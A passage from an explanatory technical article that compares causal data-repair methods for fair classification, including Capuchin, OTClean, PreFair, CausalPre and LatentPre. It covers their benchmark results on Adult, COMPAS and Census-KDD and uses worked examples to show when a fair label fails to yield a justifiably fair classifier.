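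The comparison was slightly uneven because Feldman's and Calmon's methods aim at demographic parity, which is not what the ROD measures. These methods are also meant to transform both the training and the test data, but Salimi and colleagues applied them only to the training data. Since every attribute counted as admissible, the test covered only the direct influence of sex or race, not discrimination through proxies.

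### A later benchmark

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compares 18 variants of 13 fairness methods, including Capuchin's full MaxSAT repair and its matrix factorisation. Salimi is one of the paper's four authors, so the study is not fully independent, but it uses other measures and its results are less favourable to the repairs. The table gives the study's cross-validated results for logistic regression. The *total effect* is the change in the rate of favourable predictions when an intervention changes everyone's sensitive attribute, and the *direct effect* is the part that does not run through other attributes. Both are absolute values in percentage points.

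| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: total effect | Adult: direct effect | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: total effect | COMPAS: direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84% | 16 | 5 | 68% | 27 | 13 |
| MaxSAT | 81% | 10 | 3 | 62% | 9 | 3 |
| Matrix factorisation | 78% | 10 | 2 | 62% | 12 | 4 |

Accuracy falls by three to six points. That is substantial on Adult, because predicting a low income for everybody is already right about three times in four. On COMPAS, the repair also leads to more errors about defendants who did not reoffend. Logistic regression gave a favourable prediction to 77% of them without repair, but to only 51% after the MaxSAT repair.

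None of the measures used by Islam and colleagues tests for justifiable fairness. The total effect includes influence through education and occupation, which the definition allows if these attributes are admissible. Influence through marital status is forbidden, but the direct effect leaves it out. The results therefore show that the repairs reduce the influence of sex and race, but not whether the remaining influence is permitted.

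The benchmark also leaves out the partial MaxSAT repair, because the 2019 paper didn't explain how to choose how much to repair. It therefore doesn't test the result that this repair removed half the bias while lowering accuracy by one point.

Islam and colleagues trained five types of classifier on the same repaired Adult data and found that accuracy and fairness varied noticeably with the type. They advise tuning each classifier to the repaired data. They also added errors to the COMPAS training data for half of the Black defendants and a tenth of the others, for example by swapping age and number of prior convictions. Most methods that change the data or the training process then lost 5–10% in accuracy. A repair does not distinguish recording errors from discrimination, so developers should clean the data before repairing it.

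### From repaired data to new cases

People who apply after training come from the original population, not from the repaired table. Salimi and colleagues prove that the classifier remains fair on new data under one further condition. Among people with the same admissible attributes, the sensitive and inadmissible attributes must have the same distribution in the new data as in the repaired data:

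Pr_new(s, **i** | **a**) = Pr_repaired(s, **i** | **a**)

If new applicants resemble those in the original data, independent coupling meets this condition exactly, because it changes only how the labels are distributed. In the eight-row example, two of the seven people with Z = c (29%) have X = b, and coupling preserves that share. The repair printed in the paper and matrix factorisation both raise it to 33%. MaxSAT and matrix factorisation therefore meet the condition only approximately, which makes their guarantee slightly weaker.

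A classifier that gave the same prediction to everyone with the same admissible attributes would be fair for any new population. The condition matters because real classifiers don't always do this, especially for combinations of attributes missing from the repaired data. Suppose the repair deletes the two rows with X = b and Z = c, so the only remaining person with X = b has Z = d and label b. A classifier may learn to predict label b from X = b, although Z = d explains the label equally well. It would then treat the next applicant with X = b and Z = c differently because of X, even though the repaired data satisfy the independence requirement exactly.

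Salimi and colleagues suggest repairing the test data as well to get a stricter guarantee. This could help in an experiment, but an institution deciding about real people can't delete an applicant or invent one.

Selecting attributes preserves fairness better than modifying the training data when the population changes. Galhotra and colleagues changed the strength of the sensitive attribute's effects in the test data but kept the same causal graph. Their classifiers had no difference in error rates between groups, while for methods that modify the training data the difference rose by up to 15%. A selected attribute could still become unsafe if the population change added an arrow to the graph.

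The labels in the test data are also unrepaired. If past decision-makers discriminated, a classifier that reproduces their discrimination will match these labels better than a fair one. Part of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from removing discrimination, as the developer intended.

### Faults in the datasets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few old datasets. One is Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes this task as contrived and of little social use. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which reconstructed the data from US census records, calls the threshold rather extreme and offers replacement datasets. Measured accuracy and fairness depend heavily on the threshold, so a method's ranking on Adult might change if it were lower.

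The sources also disagree about what the label means. *Retiring Adult* describes it as an individual's income, whereas Salimi and colleagues treat it as household income for married people. If it is the individual's income, marital status may still be inadmissible, but the reason can't be that the label includes a spouse's earnings.

COMPAS has a more realistic task, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists clerical errors, biased labels and data leakage (information a real predictor would not have) in its data. The published key to the German Credit data is wrong, which invalidates analyses that interpret its attributes and undermines any attempt to decide which attributes are admissible. The dataset is also small. Galhotra and colleagues tested on 200 of its records, and an accuracy of 75% on that many records has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

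### Choosing a method

A developer should first train one classifier on the admissible attributes and another on all the attributes, then compare their accuracy. If the difference is small, there is no reason to do anything more complicated. If it is large, the developer should find out which attributes account for it.

The sensitive attribute may not influence some of the additional attributes, such as qualifications at College II. Independence tests are useful for finding these attributes when there are many candidates, plenty of records and few admissible attributes. Knowledge of how the data arose should confirm each choice, because the tests can miss a proxy. If the classifier's accuracy depends on attributes that carry forbidden influence, no method can satisfy the definition without losing some of that accuracy.

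Repair is most useful when the developer must hand over the whole dataset, or when other people will choose the inputs. Independent coupling with weights is then the safest of the three solvers, since it keeps the distribution that the guarantee for new data requires. A partial repair is a compromise between accuracy and fairness. An institution that chooses it should publish the remaining discrimination instead of calling the model justifiably fair.

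## Methods for large, private or incomplete data

Capuchin's repairs suit a small, complete and representative table that the developer may read freely. Real data often fail to meet one of these conditions. Later methods each address one of these problems, but not all of them lead to a classifier that satisfies the full definition of justifiable fairness.

### Repairing data with less distortion

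When Capuchin searches for the smallest repair, it counts inserted and deleted rows, so every change costs the same. Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, measure how far the values move instead. They use *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. The user decides what each change costs. For example, changing someone's working week from 40 hours to 45 can cost less than changing it to 10. The total cost of a repair is

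Σ c(v, v′) π(v, v′)

where c(v, v′) is the cost of changing record v into record v′, and π(v, v′) is the share of the data that the repair changes in this way. OTClean looks for the cheapest repair that makes the chosen attributes conditionally independent.

The paper illustrates this with four records of three attributes each: (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Changing one of the two identical records to (1, 1, 1) would make the second and third attributes independent, but a fixed rule would have to change both or neither. OTClean therefore gives each a 50% chance of changing. In a large dataset, about half of such records change, so the repair is nearly exact.

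Finding the repair that changes the data least is NP-hard in general, so Pirhadi and colleagues approximate it by alternating between two steps. One step finds a way to move the data towards a target distribution with little change, and the other adjusts the target so that it satisfies the independence condition. An extra term favours spreading each record over many destinations, which makes the first step much faster. The procedure always converges to a repair, though not necessarily the one that changes the data least.

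For fairness, OTClean enforces

S ⫫ **I** | **A**

and changes only the inadmissible attributes. Capuchin's condition makes the label independent of S and **I**, but this one does not mention the label at all. To see what difference that makes, take a department with equal numbers of male and female applicants. A certain hobby is inadmissible, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have it. The department admitted 70% of applicants with the hobby and 60% of the others. One of the cheapest repairs removes the hobby from three in eight of the men who have it and adds it for three in eight of the women who lack it. Half of each sex then have the hobby.

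The repair does not change the labels, so in the repaired data the department still admitted 68% of the men and 62% of the women. A classifier given sex as an input will learn this gap, so the developer must leave sex out. A classifier that uses only the repaired hobby learns admission rates of 67% for applicants with the hobby and 63% for those without it. Its predictions for new applicants depend on whether the developer also repairs their records.

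| Chance of admission | New records left as they are | New records repaired in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Men, on average | 66.2% | 65% |
| Women, on average | 63.8% | 65% |
| A man with the hobby | 67% | 65.5% |
| A woman with the hobby | 67% | 67% |

The classifier fails the full definition whether or not the developer repairs new records. Without the repair, a gap of 2.4 percentage points between men and women remains when an experiment fixes the department by intervention. The repair removes that gap, which satisfies the weaker condition where the experiment fixes only the admissible attributes. But another gap appears when the experiment also fixes the hobby, because the repair itself treats men and women differently. According to Zheng and colleagues, OTClean's original tests modified the test data.

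Pirhadi and colleagues tested OTClean on Adult and COMPAS. In COMPAS they treated age and prior convictions as inadmissible, which makes the test harder than Salimi and colleagues' version, where both were admissible. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the positive label above a random person without it. They measured fairness by the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD), which compares averages and so can't detect the gap between a man and a woman who both have the hobby. OTClean's classifiers were at least as fair by this measure as those trained after Capuchin's repairs, and had a higher AUC.

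OTClean's improved results take longer to compute. On the Adult dataset, OTClean took about 20 minutes, compared with about one minute for Capuchin's matrix factorisation. On COMPAS, it took 6 to 14 minutes, depending on the cost function, compared with seven seconds for matrix factorisation.

OTClean can also reduce the harm from missing entries. Pirhadi and colleagues deleted values from a car dataset, filled the gaps with standard methods, and then used OTClean to make the number of doors independent of a car's rating given its other attributes. When the gaps depended only on other recorded attributes, models trained on the repaired data were nearly as accurate as models trained on complete data. The repair helped less when a value's absence depended on the value itself. The tests did not measure fairness.

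### Publishing data without exposing individuals

A hospital or census office that cannot share its records with a developer can instead publish synthetic data, meaning artificial records that statistically resemble the real ones. *Differential privacy* limits what such data can reveal about any individual. It requires that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. Smaller values of the parameter ε make this guarantee stricter.

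Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala (2022), in *PreFair*, add a fairness rule to an existing generator called MST, which works in four steps:

1. Count how often each value of each attribute occurs, and add random noise to the counts.
2. Choose pairs of strongly related attributes that connect all the attributes in a tree, which is a network without loops. This choice is partly random, to protect privacy.
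3. Count the combinations of values for each chosen pair, and add noise again.
4. Draw artificial records from the noisy counts.

Only the first three steps use the real data, so people can analyse the artificial records as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

A tree contains exactly one route between any two attributes. PreFair requires the route from every sensitive attribute to every outcome to pass through an admissible attribute. On Adult, for example, MST linked sex directly to income, whereas PreFair linked them through education. These links are correlations, and Pujol and colleagues do not claim to recover the true causes. The rule guarantees that, in the artificial data, the outcome is independent of the sensitive attributes given the admissible ones. PreFair allows several outcomes in one dataset because every separate release uses up some privacy.

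Finding the fair tree that preserves the most information is NP-hard, even without privacy. Pujol and colleagues offer an exhaustive search and a faster greedy method. The exhaustive search would find the best tree without noise, but it has to measure every pair of attributes, which means 91 measurements for 14 attributes. The privacy guarantee requires more noise in each measurement as the number of measurements grows. The greedy method makes only 13 random choices. On Adult, its error for pairs of attributes was at most 7% above MST's, while the error of the exhaustive search was up to 60% higher.

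The greedy method is also safer for fairness. It links an outcome only to admissible attributes or other outcomes, so it cannot link marital status to income if marital status is not admissible. The exhaustive search could produce a tree that links sex to education, education to marital status, and marital status to income. In the artificial data, sex would then be related to marital status only through education, and a classifier would learn to use marital status. But among real applicants, sex can influence marital status in other ways, so the classifier could violate the definition. A developer who uses the greedy method should still keep other outcomes out of the classifier's inputs, because they may be linked directly to the outcome it predicts.

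The table compares greedy PreFair with plain MST at ε = 1. Pujol and colleagues trained neural networks on the artificial data and tested them on the real data. The last dataset, Census-KDD, is a larger set of US census records. The conditional gap is the average difference in favourable predictions between groups with the same admissible attributes.

| PreFair's result as a percentage of MST's | Adult | COMPAS | Census-KDD |
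|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 86.2% | 99.6% |
| Conditional gap | 64.8% | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| Error in the distribution of pairs | 106.0% | 119.8% | 100.8% |

The paper's detailed figures for COMPAS, with the same classifier and privacy level, show a larger improvement, with the conditional gap falling from 0.24 to about 0.05. Some of the gap remained by either account. A classifier that used only the admissible attributes would have no conditional gap, so the trained networks must still have used other attributes.

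Artificial data with fair labels can still describe some groups less accurately than others. If the privacy noise typically shifts a count by ten, a count of 1,000 changes by 1% but a count of 50 changes by 20%. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, note that errors can also differ between groups without any privacy noise, such as when a tree is too simple to represent the relationships within one group. They suggest fitting a separate model to each group, but this leaves fewer records for each model. An office that publishes data with PreFair should therefore report the error for each group as well as the overall error.

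### Learning from a biased sample

A lender that keeps repayment records only for the people it approved cannot directly measure how fair a model would be to all applicants. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) addresses this selection bias by calculating the range of values that a fairness measure could take in the full population, given the biased sample and whatever else is known. If the worst value in the range is acceptable, the model is certifiably fair by that measure, even without an unbiased sample.

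Suppose a lender's records cover 80% of the men and 50% of the women who applied with a certain income. Its new model would approve 60% of the recorded applicants of each sex. If nothing is known about the others, the model's approval rate among all these applicants could be anywhere from 48% to 68% for men and from 30% to 80% for women. The gap could therefore be as large as 38 points in favour of men or 32 points in favour of women.

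Outside information narrows the range. If a survey shows that the model would approve between 50% and 70% of the unrecorded people of each sex, its overall approval rate is between 58% and 62% for men and between 55% and 65% for women. The gap is then at most seven percentage points in either direction. The framework can use different amounts of outside data, so a lender does not need data on every applicant.

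*Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* uses equality of odds as its main example of a fairness measure. Equality of odds compares error rates between groups, so an auditor checking for justifiable fairness would need a range for a different quantity, such as the gap between groups among people with the same admissible attributes. That range would account for the uncertainty from selection, but colliders and unrecorded common causes could still mislead the auditor, as they can with a complete sample.

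### Handling many attributes

The number of possible records grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to count or store. CausalPre, the system by Zheng and colleagues that introduced additional attributes **W**, avoids working with all the combinations at once. It aims for the distribution

Pr′(s, **i**, **a**, **w**, y) = Pr(s, **i**, **a**, **w**) Pr(y | **a**, **w**)

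The first factor keeps the relationships among all attributes except the label. The second draws a new label from the admissible and additional attributes alone. Without additional attributes, the result is exactly the distribution that Capuchin's independent coupling produces. CausalPre adds to Capuchin's method by making it practical for large tables and letting a developer keep harmless attributes, such as qualifications at College II.

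To approximate the first factor, CausalPre divides the attributes into small overlapping groups:

1. Measure how much each pair of attributes reveals about each other.
2. Start separate groups from weakly related attributes, and add each remaining attribute to the group it is most closely related to.
3. Extend the groups so that they overlap, without forming a loop.
4. Draw values for the first group. Then draw values for each further group, given the attributes it shares with an earlier one.
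5. Draw the label given the admissible and additional attributes most closely related to it.

With six attributes V₁ to V₆, for example, the groups might be {V₁, V₂}, {V₁, V₃, V₄} and {V₄, V₅, V₆}, which gives

Pr(V₁, …, V₆) ≈ Pr(V₁, V₂) Pr(V₃, V₄ | V₁) Pr(V₅, V₆ | V₄)

If each attribute has ten values, the full table has a million cells, but the three small tables have only 2,100 in total. However, the small tables lose some relationships between attributes in different groups. Finding the best groups is NP-hard, so CausalPre chooses them greedily. CausalPre outputs a new table whose rows no longer correspond to real people, but it offers no formal privacy guarantee because it adds no noise to the counts.

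Zheng and colleagues tested CausalPre on 196,130 Census-KDD records with 28 attributes, and it finished within two minutes. They measured discrimination with their own version of the ROD and utility with AUC.

| Classifier | Fall in measured discrimination on Census-KDD |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77% |
| Random forest | 69% |
| Neural network | 59% |

Utility fell by less than 0.7% in each case. Capuchin's MaxSAT repair did not finish within eight hours, and OTClean ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes. OTClean also ran out of memory on Adult, which Pirhadi and colleagues had processed in about 20 minutes. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues' version of Adult averaged about thirteen values per attribute, compared with about five in Pirhadi and colleagues' version, and so had far more combinations.

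On artificial data with 60 million records, CausalPre handled up to 70 attributes, while Capuchin's matrix factorisation ran out of memory at 20. CausalPre kept more than 99% of the original utility in these tests and reduced measured discrimination by more than half.

As with Capuchin's independent coupling, a perfect learner would do equally well if the developer dropped the sensitive and inadmissible attributes, so CausalPre's advantage is that it produces a complete table. Some of the discrimination remaining in the experiments may come from classifiers that learned chance correlations, as Zheng and colleagues suggest for the more powerful models. Some may also come from additional attributes, because the ROD does not hold them equal.

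A variant called CausalPre+ mixes the fair distribution with the original one. On Adult and Census-KDD, some discrimination could remain even when the fair distribution had a weight of 99%.

### Recovering information from inadmissible attributes

The admissible and additional attributes may leave out something that matters, because an attribute such as zip code is too ambiguous to admit or a useful one was never recorded. Zheng and colleagues designed a second system, LatentPre (2026), for these cases. In their example, a university awards scholarships by predicting academic success. Family background is sensitive, and test scores are inadmissible because wealthier students can pay for preparation and repeated attempts. But a high score from a poor student may be a sign of resilience, an unrecorded trait that helps students succeed.

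LatentPre represents such a characteristic by a hidden factor L. It assumes that L is independent of the sensitive attribute and affects both the label and some of the inadmissible attributes. In the scholarship example, there are arrows from background to score and from resilience to both score and success, but none from background or score to success.

The system first uses independence tests to find the inadmissible attributes that seem to affect the label directly. It splits them into two groups and removes the direct links between the groups. This gives evidence about L from three separate sources: the two groups and the label. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these sources are almost always enough to determine the model's probabilities, apart from the arbitrary names of L's values.

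LatentPre estimates these probabilities by alternating between calculating how likely each value of L is for each record and using these likelihoods to update the model. When the estimates converge, it draws a new dataset from the model and deletes the L column.

Zheng and colleagues simulated ambiguity by moving useful attributes to the inadmissible class, and simulated missing attributes by deleting the same number of useful ones. The table shows the average changes relative to the original data.

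| | Adult | COMPAS | Census-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous attributes: fall in discrimination | 80% | 46% | 77% |
| Ambiguous attributes: loss of utility | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Missing attributes: fall in discrimination | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Missing attributes: loss of utility | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

LatentPre had higher utility than the other methods, including CausalPre. In the ambiguous case on Census-KDD, it beat the best of them by an average of 2.2%. Much of its performance comes from the hidden factor, L. On Adult, letting L take more than one value raised a neural network's utility by about 15% with ambiguous attributes and 4% with missing ones, compared with a version in which L had only one value and so carried no information.

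### Are LatentPre's predictions justifiably fair?

The label in LatentPre's model satisfies the path criterion. Background and resilience both affect the test score, but no directed path leads from background to success. This would be enough for a classifier that could observe resilience. But LatentPre deletes L from the data, and a classifier can recover it only from the remaining attributes. What a reasonable classifier learns is

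Pr(y | s, **i**, **a**, **w**) = Σ Pr(y | l, **a**, **w**) Pr(l | s, **i**, **a**, **w**)

where the sum runs over the values l of the hidden factor. The first term does not contain s or **i**, but the second does. The prediction therefore generally depends on the inadmissible attributes, which the sensitive attribute affects.

A simple version of the scholarship example shows the effect. Suppose half of the students are from rich families and half from poor ones, and half of each group are resilient. Of the resilient students 90% succeed, compared with 30% of the others, so 60% of each group succeed. There are no admissible attributes. For simplicity, let the score be the only inadmissible attribute. (LatentPre needs at least two, but a second score would not remove the problem.)

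| Share with a high score | Resilient | Not resilient | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich students | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Poor students | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The next table shows the chance of success that a perfect learner would predict from the score alone and from the score and family background together.

| Predicted chance of success | High score | Low score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background not used: rich students | 70% | 45% | 65% |
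| Background not used: poor students | 70% | 45% | 55% |
| Background used: rich students | 67.5% | 30% | 60% |
| Background used: poor students | 75% | 50% | 60% |

Neither classifier is justifiably fair, although the label is. The classifier without background as an input favours rich students by 10 points on average, although both groups are equally likely to succeed. An experiment that changes background and fixes nothing else would reveal this gap. The classifier with background as an input gives both groups the same average prediction, but a poor student with a high score gets a better prediction than a rich student with the same score. An experiment that also fixes the score would reveal this difference.

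The usual inference from a fair label to a fair prediction fails here because the classifier lacks an input that the label depends on. Giving the classifier an estimate of L does not help, since the estimate for a new applicant has to come from the attributes the classifier already has. Zheng and colleagues suggest that powerful classifiers may exploit spurious correlations in the data, and they found less discrimination on COMPAS when they drew a larger training set from the model. In the scholarship example, however, the problem arises even with a perfect learner and unlimited data.

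The gain in utility is a warning sign, because a classifier must use sensitive or inadmissible attributes to outperform the best classifier based on admissible and additional ones. Using inadmissible attributes is harmless if the sensitive attribute influences them only through admissible ones, but then the developer could have used them directly under the path criterion, without LatentPre.

The measured fall in discrimination does not settle the question either, because the ROD does not hold the inadmissible attributes equal. If the university awarded scholarships at random with the probabilities in the last two rows of the table, the ROD would be 1, even though the awards would depend directly on family background.

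### What the independence checks establish

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether L was related to sex, race or the two combined. In every dataset and scenario, a normalised measure of mutual information was below 0.0005, where 0 means independence. Chi-square tests also found no significant relationship. The mutual information result is more informative because it shows that any relationship was very weak.

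These checks support the claim that the estimated factor is nearly independent of sex and race in the whole population. They do not test whether it remains independent among people with the same inadmissible attributes, which matters for a classifier that uses those attributes. In the scholarship example, half of rich students and half of poor students are resilient, so background and resilience would pass the checks. But among students with high scores, 75% of poor students are resilient, compared with 62.5% of rich students. This difference arises because background and resilience both affect the score, making it a collider, and conditioning on it makes them dependent.

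The checks also do not show whether L corresponds to anything real. LatentPre estimates L on the assumption that it is independent of the sensitive attribute, so a favourable result mainly confirms that the estimate satisfies this assumption. In the loan example, L is supposed to represent local economic conditions, but segregation can make those conditions differ by race. A factor that is independent of race would then capture only part of them, and the checks could not show which part.

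An institution that needs such information and wants to claim justifiable fairness would do better to record the missing characteristic directly and decide whether to treat it as admissible. A lender could do this with the announced closure of a factory, for example. If the institution would rather correct test scores for family background, counterfactual fairness is a more suitable standard.
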